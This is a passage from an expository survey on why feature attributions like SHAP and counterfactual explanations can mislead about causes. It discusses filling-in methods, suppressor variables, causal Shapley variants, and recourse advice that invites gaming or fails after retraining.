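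Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that this is a mistake. Feeding x₂ = 1 into the program doesn't change the real object, so the other inputs keep their usual distribution. Independent filling-in calculates exactly the average output after such an intervention. The original SHAP paper treated conditional filling-in as the correct method in theory and used independent filling-in to approximate it. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the correct method, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to bring it closer to conditional filling-in.

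They also ran experiments with linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Independent filling-in came much closer to this than conditional filling-in did. But for a linear model, independent filling-in gives that number by definition, so the experiments mainly show how far conditional filling-in departs from it. The case for independent filling-in therefore has to rest on the causal argument.

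### Impossible inputs

The main objection to filling in features independently is that it gives the model inputs that cannot occur. In the example, half of the cases used to calculate the output with only x₁ known have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination that no real case has.

This is harmless for f = x₁. But another model, g = 6x₁ − 5x₂, gives the same output as f for every real case, because x₂ always equals x₁, so the two models fit any training data equally well. Independent filling-in now gives x₁ a credit of 3 and x₂ a credit of −2.5, while conditional filling-in still gives each of them 0.25. An engineer who worries that the two columns may one day differ needs to know that g is not the same as f, but someone who only wants an account of past decisions may find the large opposing numbers baffling.

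Sarpong and Commey call a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". Relying on these inputs also leaves room for fraud. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated on realistic data but not on the odd combinations that SHAP uses to examine it, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Conditional filling-in avoids those combinations, but it requires estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones for every set of features, which is very hard when there are many features. For ordinary tables of data, they recommend using independent filling-in by default and discussing the conditional version where a correlation is meaningful.

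Neither choice makes the attributions measure causal effects. In the invented population of 1,000, where the average risk is 11%, a perfect model predicts a 20% risk for a smoker with stained fingers if the data include a column for smoking, and 16.4% if they don't.

| Columns in the records | Filling-in | Credit for smoking | Credit for stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and stains | Independent | 9 points | 0 |
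| Smoking and stains | Conditional | 6.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Stains only | Either | – | 5.4 points |

Independent filling-in appears to show that the stains are harmless, but only because the model can use a smoking column instead. Without that column, both versions attribute 5.4 points to the stains. That figure correctly describes the model, but washing off the stains would not prevent cancer.

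SHAP's software adds to the confusion by calling independent filling-in "interventional". Flaxman and colleagues point out that this method matches an intervention on the real features only if no feature influences another. In their simulations, the choice between three versions of SHAP hardly affected how well the attributions matched the true effects.

Attributions are also a poor guide to which features a model could do without. In the copying example, independent filling-in gives x₁ all the credit, yet a model retrained without x₁ would predict just as well from x₂. Ma and Tourani (2020) show more generally in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that removing a feature with a high Shapley value need not hurt prediction, while removing one with a low value can.

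The credit can also fall on a different copy each time someone trains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of nearly interchangeable features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to match each model, a stable one has to be the same for both, and a complete one has to put one feature above the other. For the lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, the ratio between the two features' credit can be infinite. Averaging over many retrained models makes the scores stable but leaves the two features roughly tied.

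### Suppressor variables

In a simple example, one electrode on a person's scalp picks up a brain signal s plus electrical noise n, so x₁ = s + n, and a second picks up only the noise, so x₂ = n. The signal and the noise are independent. A model trained to recover the signal should learn x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal in size, although x₂ is unrelated to s. If the first electrode picked up twice as much noise, so that x₁ = s + 2n, the weights would be 1 and −2, and the electrode that carries no signal would look twice as important as the one that does.

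Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised the problem in 2014 for brain imaging, where a researcher could locate activity at the wrong electrode by reading a map of model weights as a map of brain activity. The signal and the noise both affect the first electrode's reading, which makes it a collider, like the smoke alarm in the earlier example. The second electrode therefore becomes informative once the model includes that reading.

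Shapley values do not remove the problem, because whether a feature is credited with raising or lowering the output can depend on how missing features are filled in. Suppose s and n are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and that s = 2 and n = 1. Then x₁ = s + n = 3, x₂ = n = 1, and the model's output is x₁ − x₂ = 2. Independent filling-in credits x₁ with 3 and x₂ with −1. With conditional filling-in, the best estimate of s is 1.5 from x₁ alone and 0 from x₂ alone. Adding x₂ therefore contributes 0 when it is added first and 0.5 when it is added second. Shapley values average the two orders, so x₂ gets 0.25 and x₁ gets the remaining 1.75.

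*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including both versions of SHAP, partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for several methods and finds that they cannot give a suppressor zero importance when it correlates with another feature. Keeping only the top-ranked features typically doesn't solve this problem, as the weights of 1 and −2 illustrate. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods also did poorly on simulated data with known suppressors.

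These works treat a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That requirement is reasonable for a scientist looking for brain activity. An engineer debugging the model would want x₂ to get credit even without an association, because it affects the output, and without it half of the variation in the signal would remain unexplained. But that credit would be misleading as a claim about the brain. Requiring an association wouldn't make attributions causal, either, since stained fingers are associated with lung cancer but don't cause it.

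### The impossibility theorem

Attributions can be uninformative even about the model. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the five incomes in the table are equally common among past applicants. An applicant earning 40,000 asks whether a higher income would improve their score.

| Income | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
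| Score from model B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a single feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. It is +0.1 for both models. But an extra 10,000 would raise the score under model A and lower it under model B, so the Shapley value doesn't show which way the score would move.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a general result. It covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The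 theorem also assumes that the model could come from a moderately rich class, one that includes functions that can bend near the applicant and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

Under these assumptions, a rule that uses the attribution to infer how the model behaves near an input can do no better than random guessing. If the rule correctly identifies 80% of the cases where a higher income would help, it may also wrongly flag 80% of the cases where it wouldn't. The researchers report the same problem in neural networks trained on real data.

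This is a worst-case result, so it does not give the error rate for a typical model. There are still several ways to find out how changing a feature would affect a model's output. For a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the average recovers the weight, which answers the applicant's question. For very small changes, the model's slope at that point gives the answer. Anyone who can run the model can also enter an income of 50,000 and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such repeated queries can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. The narrower version is more useful because it implies that people with a specific question about a model should test that question directly.

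### Three common misreadings

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement from published applied papers and argue that no standard attribution method supports any of them without strong extra assumptions.

A feature's attribution is not the amount the prediction would change if the feature were raised by one unit. In Model B, income has an attribution of +0.1, but raising it lowers the score. Nor does a larger attribution mean that a feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon, since the electrode that records only noise can still have a large attribution.

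The remaining statement, that a feature caused the prediction, is easier to defend. A model's inputs cause its output, and independent filling-in measures this limited kind of causal effect. But the size of the effect depends on the comparison. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the model f = x₁x₂ when both features are 1. If the comparison is a case where both are 0, each feature gets half of the credit. If it is a case where x₁ is already 1 and x₂ is 0, x₂ gets all the credit. Both answers are correct, so readers can't interpret the attributions unless the paper also states the comparison.

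Their checklist for researchers therefore includes the reference cases and the way of filling in missing features. They cite a finding that the rankings from six attribution methods had a median correlation below 0.5 for the same predictions. Different choices may explain part of this disagreement, because they change what each method measures.

### Adding causal knowledge to Shapley values

Several researchers have tried to make attributions causal by changing how the missing features are filled in. *Causal Shapley Values* uses v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where the intervention now takes place in the world and can affect the other features. This requires a causal graph. Asymmetric Shapley values instead count only the orders in which causes are added before their effects, and so give up the requirement that interchangeable features get equal shares. They can work with a partly known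 graph.

Bucur (2025), a co-author of the causal version, uses two graphs in a set of slides to show why the direction of the arrows matters. Suppose a model predicts strokes from blood pressure, x₂, and ignores another feature, x₁. When x₁ is one unit above its average, blood pressure is on average 0.8 units above its own. This could be because x₁ is salt in the diet, which raises blood pressure, or damage to the retina, which high blood pressure causes. If the model's output is simply x₂ and a patient has both features one unit above average, the credit for x₁ is as follows.

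| Method | x₁ is salt | x₁ is retinal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filling-in | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional filling-in | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.4 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8 | 0 |

In every row, blood pressure gets the rest of the total of 1. Only the last two methods distinguish salt from retinal damage, and only because someone has specified the direction of causation. Eating one unit less salt would lower the model's output by 0.8, so the asymmetric version gives salt its full effect. Causal Shapley values give salt half of that, because they also count the order in which blood pressure is added before salt.

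Both methods explain the model's output, f(X), not the outcome, so causal Shapley values still credit suppressors, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows. In the electrode example, they give x₂ a credit of −1 because changing x₂ changes the model's output. The credit matches that from independent filling-in because neither reading influences the other. The do-Shapley variant replaces the output with the real outcome Y, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. It gives both readings zero credit because neither affects the brain.

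*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) relies on demanding assumptions. The causal graph must be known, and the graph and data together must determine the effect of every combination of interventions. The graph may include hidden confounders only if these effects can still be determined.

When nobody knows the graph, a program can try to learn it from data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does before calculating attributions. But several graphs often fit the same data equally well, as with salt and retinal damage. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* therefore calculates attributions for each candidate graph and returns a list. The list shows uncertainty that a single number would hide, but someone deciding whether to recommend less salt would still have to choose between attributions of 0.4 and 0.

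Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask how much an analyst can learn without a graph, just by changing one input of a model and holding the others fixed. They proved that the average output changes if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly,
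- the data contain no independences that the causal graph doesn't imply,
- no relevant variable is missing from the data, and
- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

Experts can often check the last condition, because they usually know which measurements come after the outcome. The other conditions are harder to check. The company had recorded everything that mattered, but the renewal model still relied on advertising because it had not learned the exact probabilities.

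Cheng and colleagues extend the result to some missing causes, but they count an observed effect of a missing cause as a suitable substitute for it. That may be acceptable for judging whether a model is sensible, but not for planning an intervention. Stained fingers are an observed effect of smoking, so they would count as a suitable substitute for it, and acting on them would lead to the soap campaign again.

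### Learning to predict intervention effects

FADO, the method that Flaxman and colleagues propose, leaves out the predictive model altogether. It takes a table of observations and estimates, for each feature, how much the average outcome would change if someone set that feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above:

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y

Dividing by σ_Y, the outcome's standard deviation, puts all effects on the same scale.

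To train it, the researchers wrote simulators for 11 families of causal systems, some with straight-line relationships, some with curves, and some with hidden confounders. Each training example is a table drawn from a random system. The simulator calculates the true effects from that system, and a neural network learns to predict them from the table alone. After 150,000 training steps, the network can process a new table without a user supplying a graph or specifying the treatment column.

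They tested it on 500 new simulated systems of each kind, with five features each. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true effects. LiNGAM is an older method that infers which variables cause which from the shape of the noise.

| Kind of system | SHAP | Plain correlation with the outcome | LiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise not normally distributed | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
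| Linear, normally distributed noise | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Polynomial | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Linear with a hidden confounder | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Numbers and categories mixed | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

SHAP did worse than a plain correlation in every row. Causal Shapley values did not do much better in a similar test, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.77, although they were calculated using the complete true system. Do-Shapley reached 0.94 or more with the same information, which supports the point about explaining the model's output instead of the outcome.

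FADO's results are impressive on test systems from the same simulators as its training data, but mixed elsewhere. One test used a real marketing experiment in which a company had emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added misleading columns, including a noisy copy of the outcome. FADO estimated an effect of +1.03 for the copy, which has no effect, and −0.01 for the email, whose effect in the experiment was +0.22. When the researchers applied a standard causal estimator to each column in turn, it also assigned a false effect to the copy. An analyst who knew that this column recorded something after the visit would have deleted it.

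In another test, on a physical device with adjustable lights and several sensors, FADO estimated one passive sensor's effect at 0.92, higher than its estimate for any actual cause, although the true effect is zero. An ordinary adjustment based on the device's published causal graph gave an estimate of 0.03. When the researchers resampled the data, FADO's estimates varied most for passive sensors like this one, which could serve as a warning. However, its 95% confidence intervals are much too narrow and contained the true effect in only 39% to 82% of cases, depending on the kind of system.

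FADO did better on 124 real randomised trials, where its estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results. But random assignment removes confounding, so this is weak evidence of how well it would work on ordinary records.

For such records, the crucial assumption is about hidden confounders. About a sixth of the training tables come from systems with one hidden variable that influences three of the observed ones. If the real system has several hidden confounders, or much stronger ones, the training gives no assurance that the estimates are right. Hidden confounders lower the accuracy even within the simulated families, where do-Shapley with the true system scores 0.94 and FADO scores 0.80 when a confounder is present.

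More data would not close that gap. When several causal systems fit the same observations, FADO's estimate tends towards the average of their effects, weighted by how often the simulators produce each system. Flaxman and colleagues calculate this for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.6. If X causes Y, the effect τ is 1.2, and if Y causes X, it is 0, but the observations are identical. With equal weights the best estimate is 0.6, which is wrong in both cases, and they prove that no method using only these observations can guarantee a smaller squared error. The same reasoning applies to a hidden confounder. Given only the records of stained fingers and illness, a method of this kind would have to average over worlds where washing helps and worlds where it doesn't, using weights set by whoever wrote the simulator.

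## Advice drawn from counterfactual explanations

People who are refused a loan usually want to know what they can do about it. Attributions don't tell them, as the two lending models in the previous section showed. A counterfactual explanation is more direct, because it states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan if they had earned £45,000. They propose that companies give such explanations for all automated decisions.

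To find one, a program keeps the trained model f fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's actual data and y′ the output they would have liked. The first term is large when the output misses y′, and the second when x′ is far from x. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. As a measure of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies between people. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result fits into a sentence.

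Wachter and colleagues want counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what they could change to get a better one. Making such changes is known as recourse. European law has given these explanations some support since 2025, when the Court of Justice said in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit scoring case, that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result.

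A counterfactual explanation describes the model, and using it as advice requires further assumptions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists several, including that the changes correspond to real actions and that the model stays the same over time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) adds some that applicants make without noticing. Applicants who are told that another $10,000 in the bank would have been enough will assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the answer still holds if something else in their finances changes in the meantime. With a complex model, either assumption can be false.

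### When features affect one another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000 and is refused. The nearest changes that would reverse the decision are raising the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000.

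But people who earn more can save more. Karimi and colleagues assume that savings equal 30% of salary plus a personal amount, which for this applicant is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500. Each extra dollar of salary then adds $2.50 to the score, $1 directly and $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 closes the gap of $25,000. The last row of the table is an invented variation in which the better-paid job is in an expensive city.

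| Situation | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Smaller raise, 30% of it saved | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |
| Large raise, higher rent | 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

In the original example, the only problem is that the suggested raise is two and a half times as large as necessary. In the expensive city, however, the applicant gets exactly the suggested salary but is no closer to the loan. Karimi and colleagues make the same point with a rice paddy. An explanation might suggest a higher location to improve the yield, but higher land is also colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

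They prove that changing the features in the explanation is, in general, guaranteed to produce the inputs it describes only if those features affect no others. Otherwise the person has to keep the other features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. They propose searching instead for the set of interventions that takes the least effort. For each candidate set, the program uses a causal model to calculate how the person's other features would change, as in the calculation with the $2,500, and then checks the resulting decision. This method requires the equations that link the features and assumes there are no hidden confounders.

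*Show Me How* (2025) proposes a lighter remedy for health advice, using rules to filter out bad suggestions. For example, an algorithm that treats features as independent might tell a young overweight patient to exercise less to lower their risk. The rules can only catch advice that somebody already knows is wrong.

### Explanations that leave out a reason

A computed counterfactual at least flips the model's output when someone enters the new values, but a language model's written explanation may not identify a change that would flip the decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on decisions by seven systems of explicit rules, including American food assistance, public housing and student aid. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude them. Gemma-4-12B cited only the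 assets. If the family got its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be turned down because of the home.

Arunkumar checked whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision if the request stayed the same. When a denial had several reasons and the explanation completely named at least one, the explanation failed this test 37% of the time. The five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed it for 92% to 99% of such denials, but most of the reasoning models tested passed it for fewer than 80% when there were four or more independent reasons.

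Checking whether the cited reasons were correct was no better than chance at finding the failures, with an AUROC of 0.49. A strong language model found them when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. The test is lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the cited facts would help, even if the explanation doesn't specify that change.

### Gaming and improvement

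Advice that reliably flips a model's decision can still be bad. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score, which makes them no more likely to repay a loan, and treats this as a causal problem. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls an action "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and "improvement" if it makes the outcome better.

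König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that admits untested visitors if a model rates their risk of having Covid as low. The model uses symptoms, so a visitor can get in by suppressing a cough with cough drops. Karimi and colleagues' method could also recommend the cough drops because, although it accounts for how features affect each other, it still aims to change the model's output.

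König and colleagues change the goal. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, x the person's present features and γ a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Suppressing a symptom doesn't change whether someone is infected, so the method recommends only actions on causes, such as vaccination.

The person also wants the model to accept them after they improve. Suppose people who take the action have a 95% chance of a good outcome, the model's average prediction for them is also 95%, and it accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%. Predictions are at most 1 for those it accepts and below 0.5 for those it rejects. If a share η are accepted, then 0.95 ≤ η + 0.5(1 − η), so η is at least 90%.

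In simulations with known causal systems, König and colleagues compared their improvement-focused method with counterfactual explanations and with Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse. In one simulation, a model predicted programmers' skill partly from their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both older methods recommended that every applicant polish their GitHub profile, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code), and almost nobody became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort but did improve applicants' skill. Other models trained on the same data nearly always accepted these applicants too, but were unlikely to accept those who had followed the older methods' recommendations.

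In another system, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. Even so, causal recourse led to improvement in only about half of cases, because it recommended only enough change to reach the model's 50% threshold.

The simulations supplied the correct causal knowledge, which a lender would have to obtain. The simpler version of the method requires the causal graph and assumes there are no hidden confounders, while the version tailored to individuals requires every equation in the causal model. The need for causal knowledge seems unavoidable, because *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) cites a proof that learning to reward improvement always involves solving a causal inference problem. A lender could instead drop the features that are easy to game, but these can be among the most predictive.

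### Retraining after people follow the advice

Lenders and employers retrain their models, and the new data include people who acted on the old model's advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ask whether the new model would still accept them. For example, a company might tell rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub. Some tools generate commits every day. Once many applicants use them, activity no longer indicates skill, so a retrained model gives it no weight and again rejects the applicants who followed the company's advice.

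The researchers tested this with five kinds of simulated system and a causal model fitted to real data on college grades. In the college example, retraining lowered the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse by nearly 80%. People who had followed improvement-focused advice were accepted at the same rate after retraining in every setting. The researchers had deliberately made an effect of the outcome easier to change than a cause, so the experiment shows how much damage gaming does but not how often ordinary advice leads to it.

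Advice to change a cause can also be self-defeating. In another of their examples, a company invites applicants who have at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Among graduates, 55% are qualified and all are active on GitHub. Among non-graduates, 45% are qualified, and only the qualified ones are active. The model therefore rejects the inactive non-graduates, and the company advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but only 18% of them become qualified, because they lack a trait that matters for the job, such as autonomy. They are now active on GitHub like all other graduates, so the model can't distinguish them from the rest.

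Suppose the next round has 400 ordinary graduates, 220 of whom are qualified, and 200 who took the advice, 36 of whom are qualified. Then 256 of the 600 graduates, or 43%, are qualified. The retrained model rejects every graduate, including those who never needed advice.

A method that recommended only actions with a high chance of improvement wouldn't have recommended the degree to people with an 18% chance. The more general remedy is to leave effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, out of the model, but this may make it much less accurate. König and colleagues also prove that advice restricted to causes stays valid under some conditions, such as when hidden influences change at random between applications, or when all relationships are linear with added noise.

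Avasarala and colleagues design the model and the advice together. In their simulations, a lender repeatedly retrains its model on data from people who have responded to the latest version, until the model stops changing. This took a few rounds with data on Taiwanese credit card customers, but it never happened with partly artificial loan data when people responded strongly. This approach also needs a known causal graph.

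### More mistakes, even with real improvement

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) describes a problem that arises even without gaming or retraining. The nearest input that flips a decision lies on the boundary between rejection and acceptance. For the most accurate possible model, good and bad outcomes are equally likely at that boundary. Advice therefore moves people whose outcome was fairly predictable to a point where the model's predictions are no better than chance.

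In the worked example, the model initially rejects half of all applicants, and its error rate is roughly 10%. All rejected applicants then follow the advice, and their chance of a good outcome truly rises to 50%. The model now accepts them all and is wrong about half of them, or 25% of all applicants. Including its mistakes about applicants it had accepted from the start, the error rate is 31%. If the advice had led only to gaming, the error rate would have been 50%.

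Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial. But their measure counts only mistakes and weights both kinds equally. In the example with real improvement, many more people can repay than before. Whether that outweighs the additional defaults depends on what a default costs the borrower and the lender. A lender that loses more from a default than it earns from a good loan would set a stricter threshold, and people at that boundary would have a better than even chance of repaying.

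On two real datasets, about income and home equity loans, the error rate rose for most combinations of model and method. There were exceptions, such as one model whose error on the income data fell from 15% to 5%. The researchers used a separately trained model to simulate what would have happened if people had followed the advice, rather than observing real people.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can move its approval boundary in advance, so that the same people get loans as before. If applicants respond by gaming the model, they go to some trouble and nothing else changes. If they respond by improving, some borrowers have to become safer to get a loan they would have got anyway, and the lender makes fewer mistakes.

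When the number of places is fixed, the threshold rises as applicants improve, without any such plan. Suppose a university admits the best 100 applicants, all of whom score at least 80, and 150 rejected applicants work their way up to exactly 80. The original 100 still score at least as high, so hardly any of the 150 get in. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing whom to advise and which score they should aim for, taking the rise in the threshold into account. In simulations using real and artificial data, this got more of the rejected applicants accepted than advice based on the old threshold. But with a fixed number of places, everyone who gets in this way displaces someone else, even if their improvement is real.

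### Contesting a decision

These objections don't affect people who want to understand or challenge a decision. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For black students with below-average predictions, the smallest changes that raised the prediction to average included changing their race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

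Counterfactual explanations can also help people find errors in their records. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have got them the loan may notice that the lender has the wrong income on file. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats features as independent. They defended this partly by pointing to such errors, since a typing error in someone's income has no effect on their savings. They also conceded that links between features can make the explanations less useful as a guide to future behaviour.

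In their work on improvement, König and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations for contesting a decision, which have to be faithful to the model, from advice, which has to be faithful to the process that produces the outcome. If a model rates someone's Covid risk as high because of their country of origin, advice to get vaccinated may be sound, but it conceals the grounds for a complaint. They suggest giving such a person both the explanation and the advice. The difference would need to be clear, because experiments discussed later show that people can mistake a statement about a model for a causal claim about the world.

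Wachter and colleagues also suggest that a lender could promise a loan by contract to anyone who meets the terms of an explanation within a set time. This would protect applicants if the lender later retrained its model or raised its threshold. König and colleagues object that if the terms allow gaming, the lender commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong.

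## When training on prediction produces causal knowledge

The sounder methods for giving advice in the previous section need a causal graph, which somebody has to supply. A model that predicts well may already contain one that people could read out, depending on what the model learned from. High accuracy is weak evidence either way.

### Two causal graphs that fit the same records

Suppose a factory records each hour whether a pump vibrates (X) and whether it overheats (Y). In 100 typical hours, both happen in 30, only vibration in 10, only overheating in 20, and neither in 40. One engineer thinks that vibration causes overheating and writes the probability of each record as P(X)P(Y|X). Another thinks that overheating causes vibration and writes it as P(Y)P(X|Y).

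| | Vibration causes overheating | Overheating causes vibration |
|---|---|---|
| How often the cause occurs | 40% | 50% |
| How often the effect follows, with and without the cause | 75% and 33% | 60% and 20% |
| Chance of both in the same hour | 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% |
| Overheating after someone stops the vibration | 33% | 50% |
| Vibration after someone cools the pump | 40% | 20% |

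The other three combinations match in the same way. Every possible record has the same probability under both descriptions, so they fit any amount of data equally well, as the two explanations of the stained fingers did. A network trained to predict overheating from vibration will learn the 75% and the 33%, which are correct under both descriptions, but the factory can't use them to decide whether to buy a damper or a fan.

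*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses two ways to learn causes from data. One is to make extra assumptions about how the data arise, as LiNGAM does about the shape of the noise distribution. The other is to use data from changed conditions. If the factory installs a fan to cool the pump and vibration also becomes rarer, heat must affect vibration, provided that the fan does nothing else to the pump.

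### What adapting to interventions requires

Richens and Everitt's main result is about agents, systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. They proved that an agent which makes good decisions after a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model.

Suppose a manager decides each hour whether to keep a mechanic on standby for the pump, which costs $40 and saves $100 if the pump overheats. Standby is worthwhile when the chance of overheating is above 40%. The manager then learns that a new mounting has stopped the vibration. If vibration causes overheating, the chance has fallen to 33% and the mechanic can go home. If overheating causes vibration, the chance is still 50% and the mechanic should stay. A manager who reliably makes the right choice must have information about which one causes the other.

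The manager's decisions can also reveal the probabilities. If a lottery stops the vibration with probability p and otherwise makes the pump overheat, the overall chance of overheating is pa + (1 − p), where a is the chance of overheating once the vibration has stopped. If a manager who always decides correctly sends the mechanic home only when p is above 0.9, then 0.9a + 0.1 = 0.4, so a is one third, as in the table. Richens and Everitt's proof uses this method for whole graphs, finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes and calculating the arrows and probabilities from them.

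They measure the agent's performance by its regret, δ, which is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If δ is zero for every mixture, the decisions determine the graph and the probabilities exactly for all variables that influence the payoff, including those the agent never observes. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem has several premises:

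- The agent does well after interventions on every relevant variable, and after any mixture of them. It learns what has changed but gets no chance to retrain.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff, just as the mechanic on standby doesn't keep the pump cool.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

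Richens and Everitt expect that the third premise can be relaxed. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.

A passive predictor doesn't meet the first premise. Its training rewards accuracy on data like those it has already seen and never tests it after an intervention. The theorem doesn't apply to the X-ray models for COVID-19, for instance, because they did much worse on outside images. Richens and Everitt's example of an agent that might meet the premise is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To judge these patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce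 symptoms.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit two causal graphs equally well, further training on the same data can't make the agent's decisions reliable under interventions. The theorem doesn't show that someone could find the causal model by looking inside the network, either. The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions under many different interventions, and the same information could be spread through the network in a form nobody recognises.

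### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the study of planetary motion, prediction came before explanation. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other moving bodies. Both accounts predict the path of an undisturbed planet, but if something knocks the planet off course, Newton's law can still predict its path after the old ellipse no longer does.

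In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would take the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets outside its training data. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet didn't move.

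To find out what the network had learned, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe. They trained the network a little further on a small new task and looked at how it generalised from the few examples, rather than reading its activations as the probes described earlier do. A network that has learned Newton's laws should generalise according to the state, which consists of each planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity. Together, these quantities determine what happens next.

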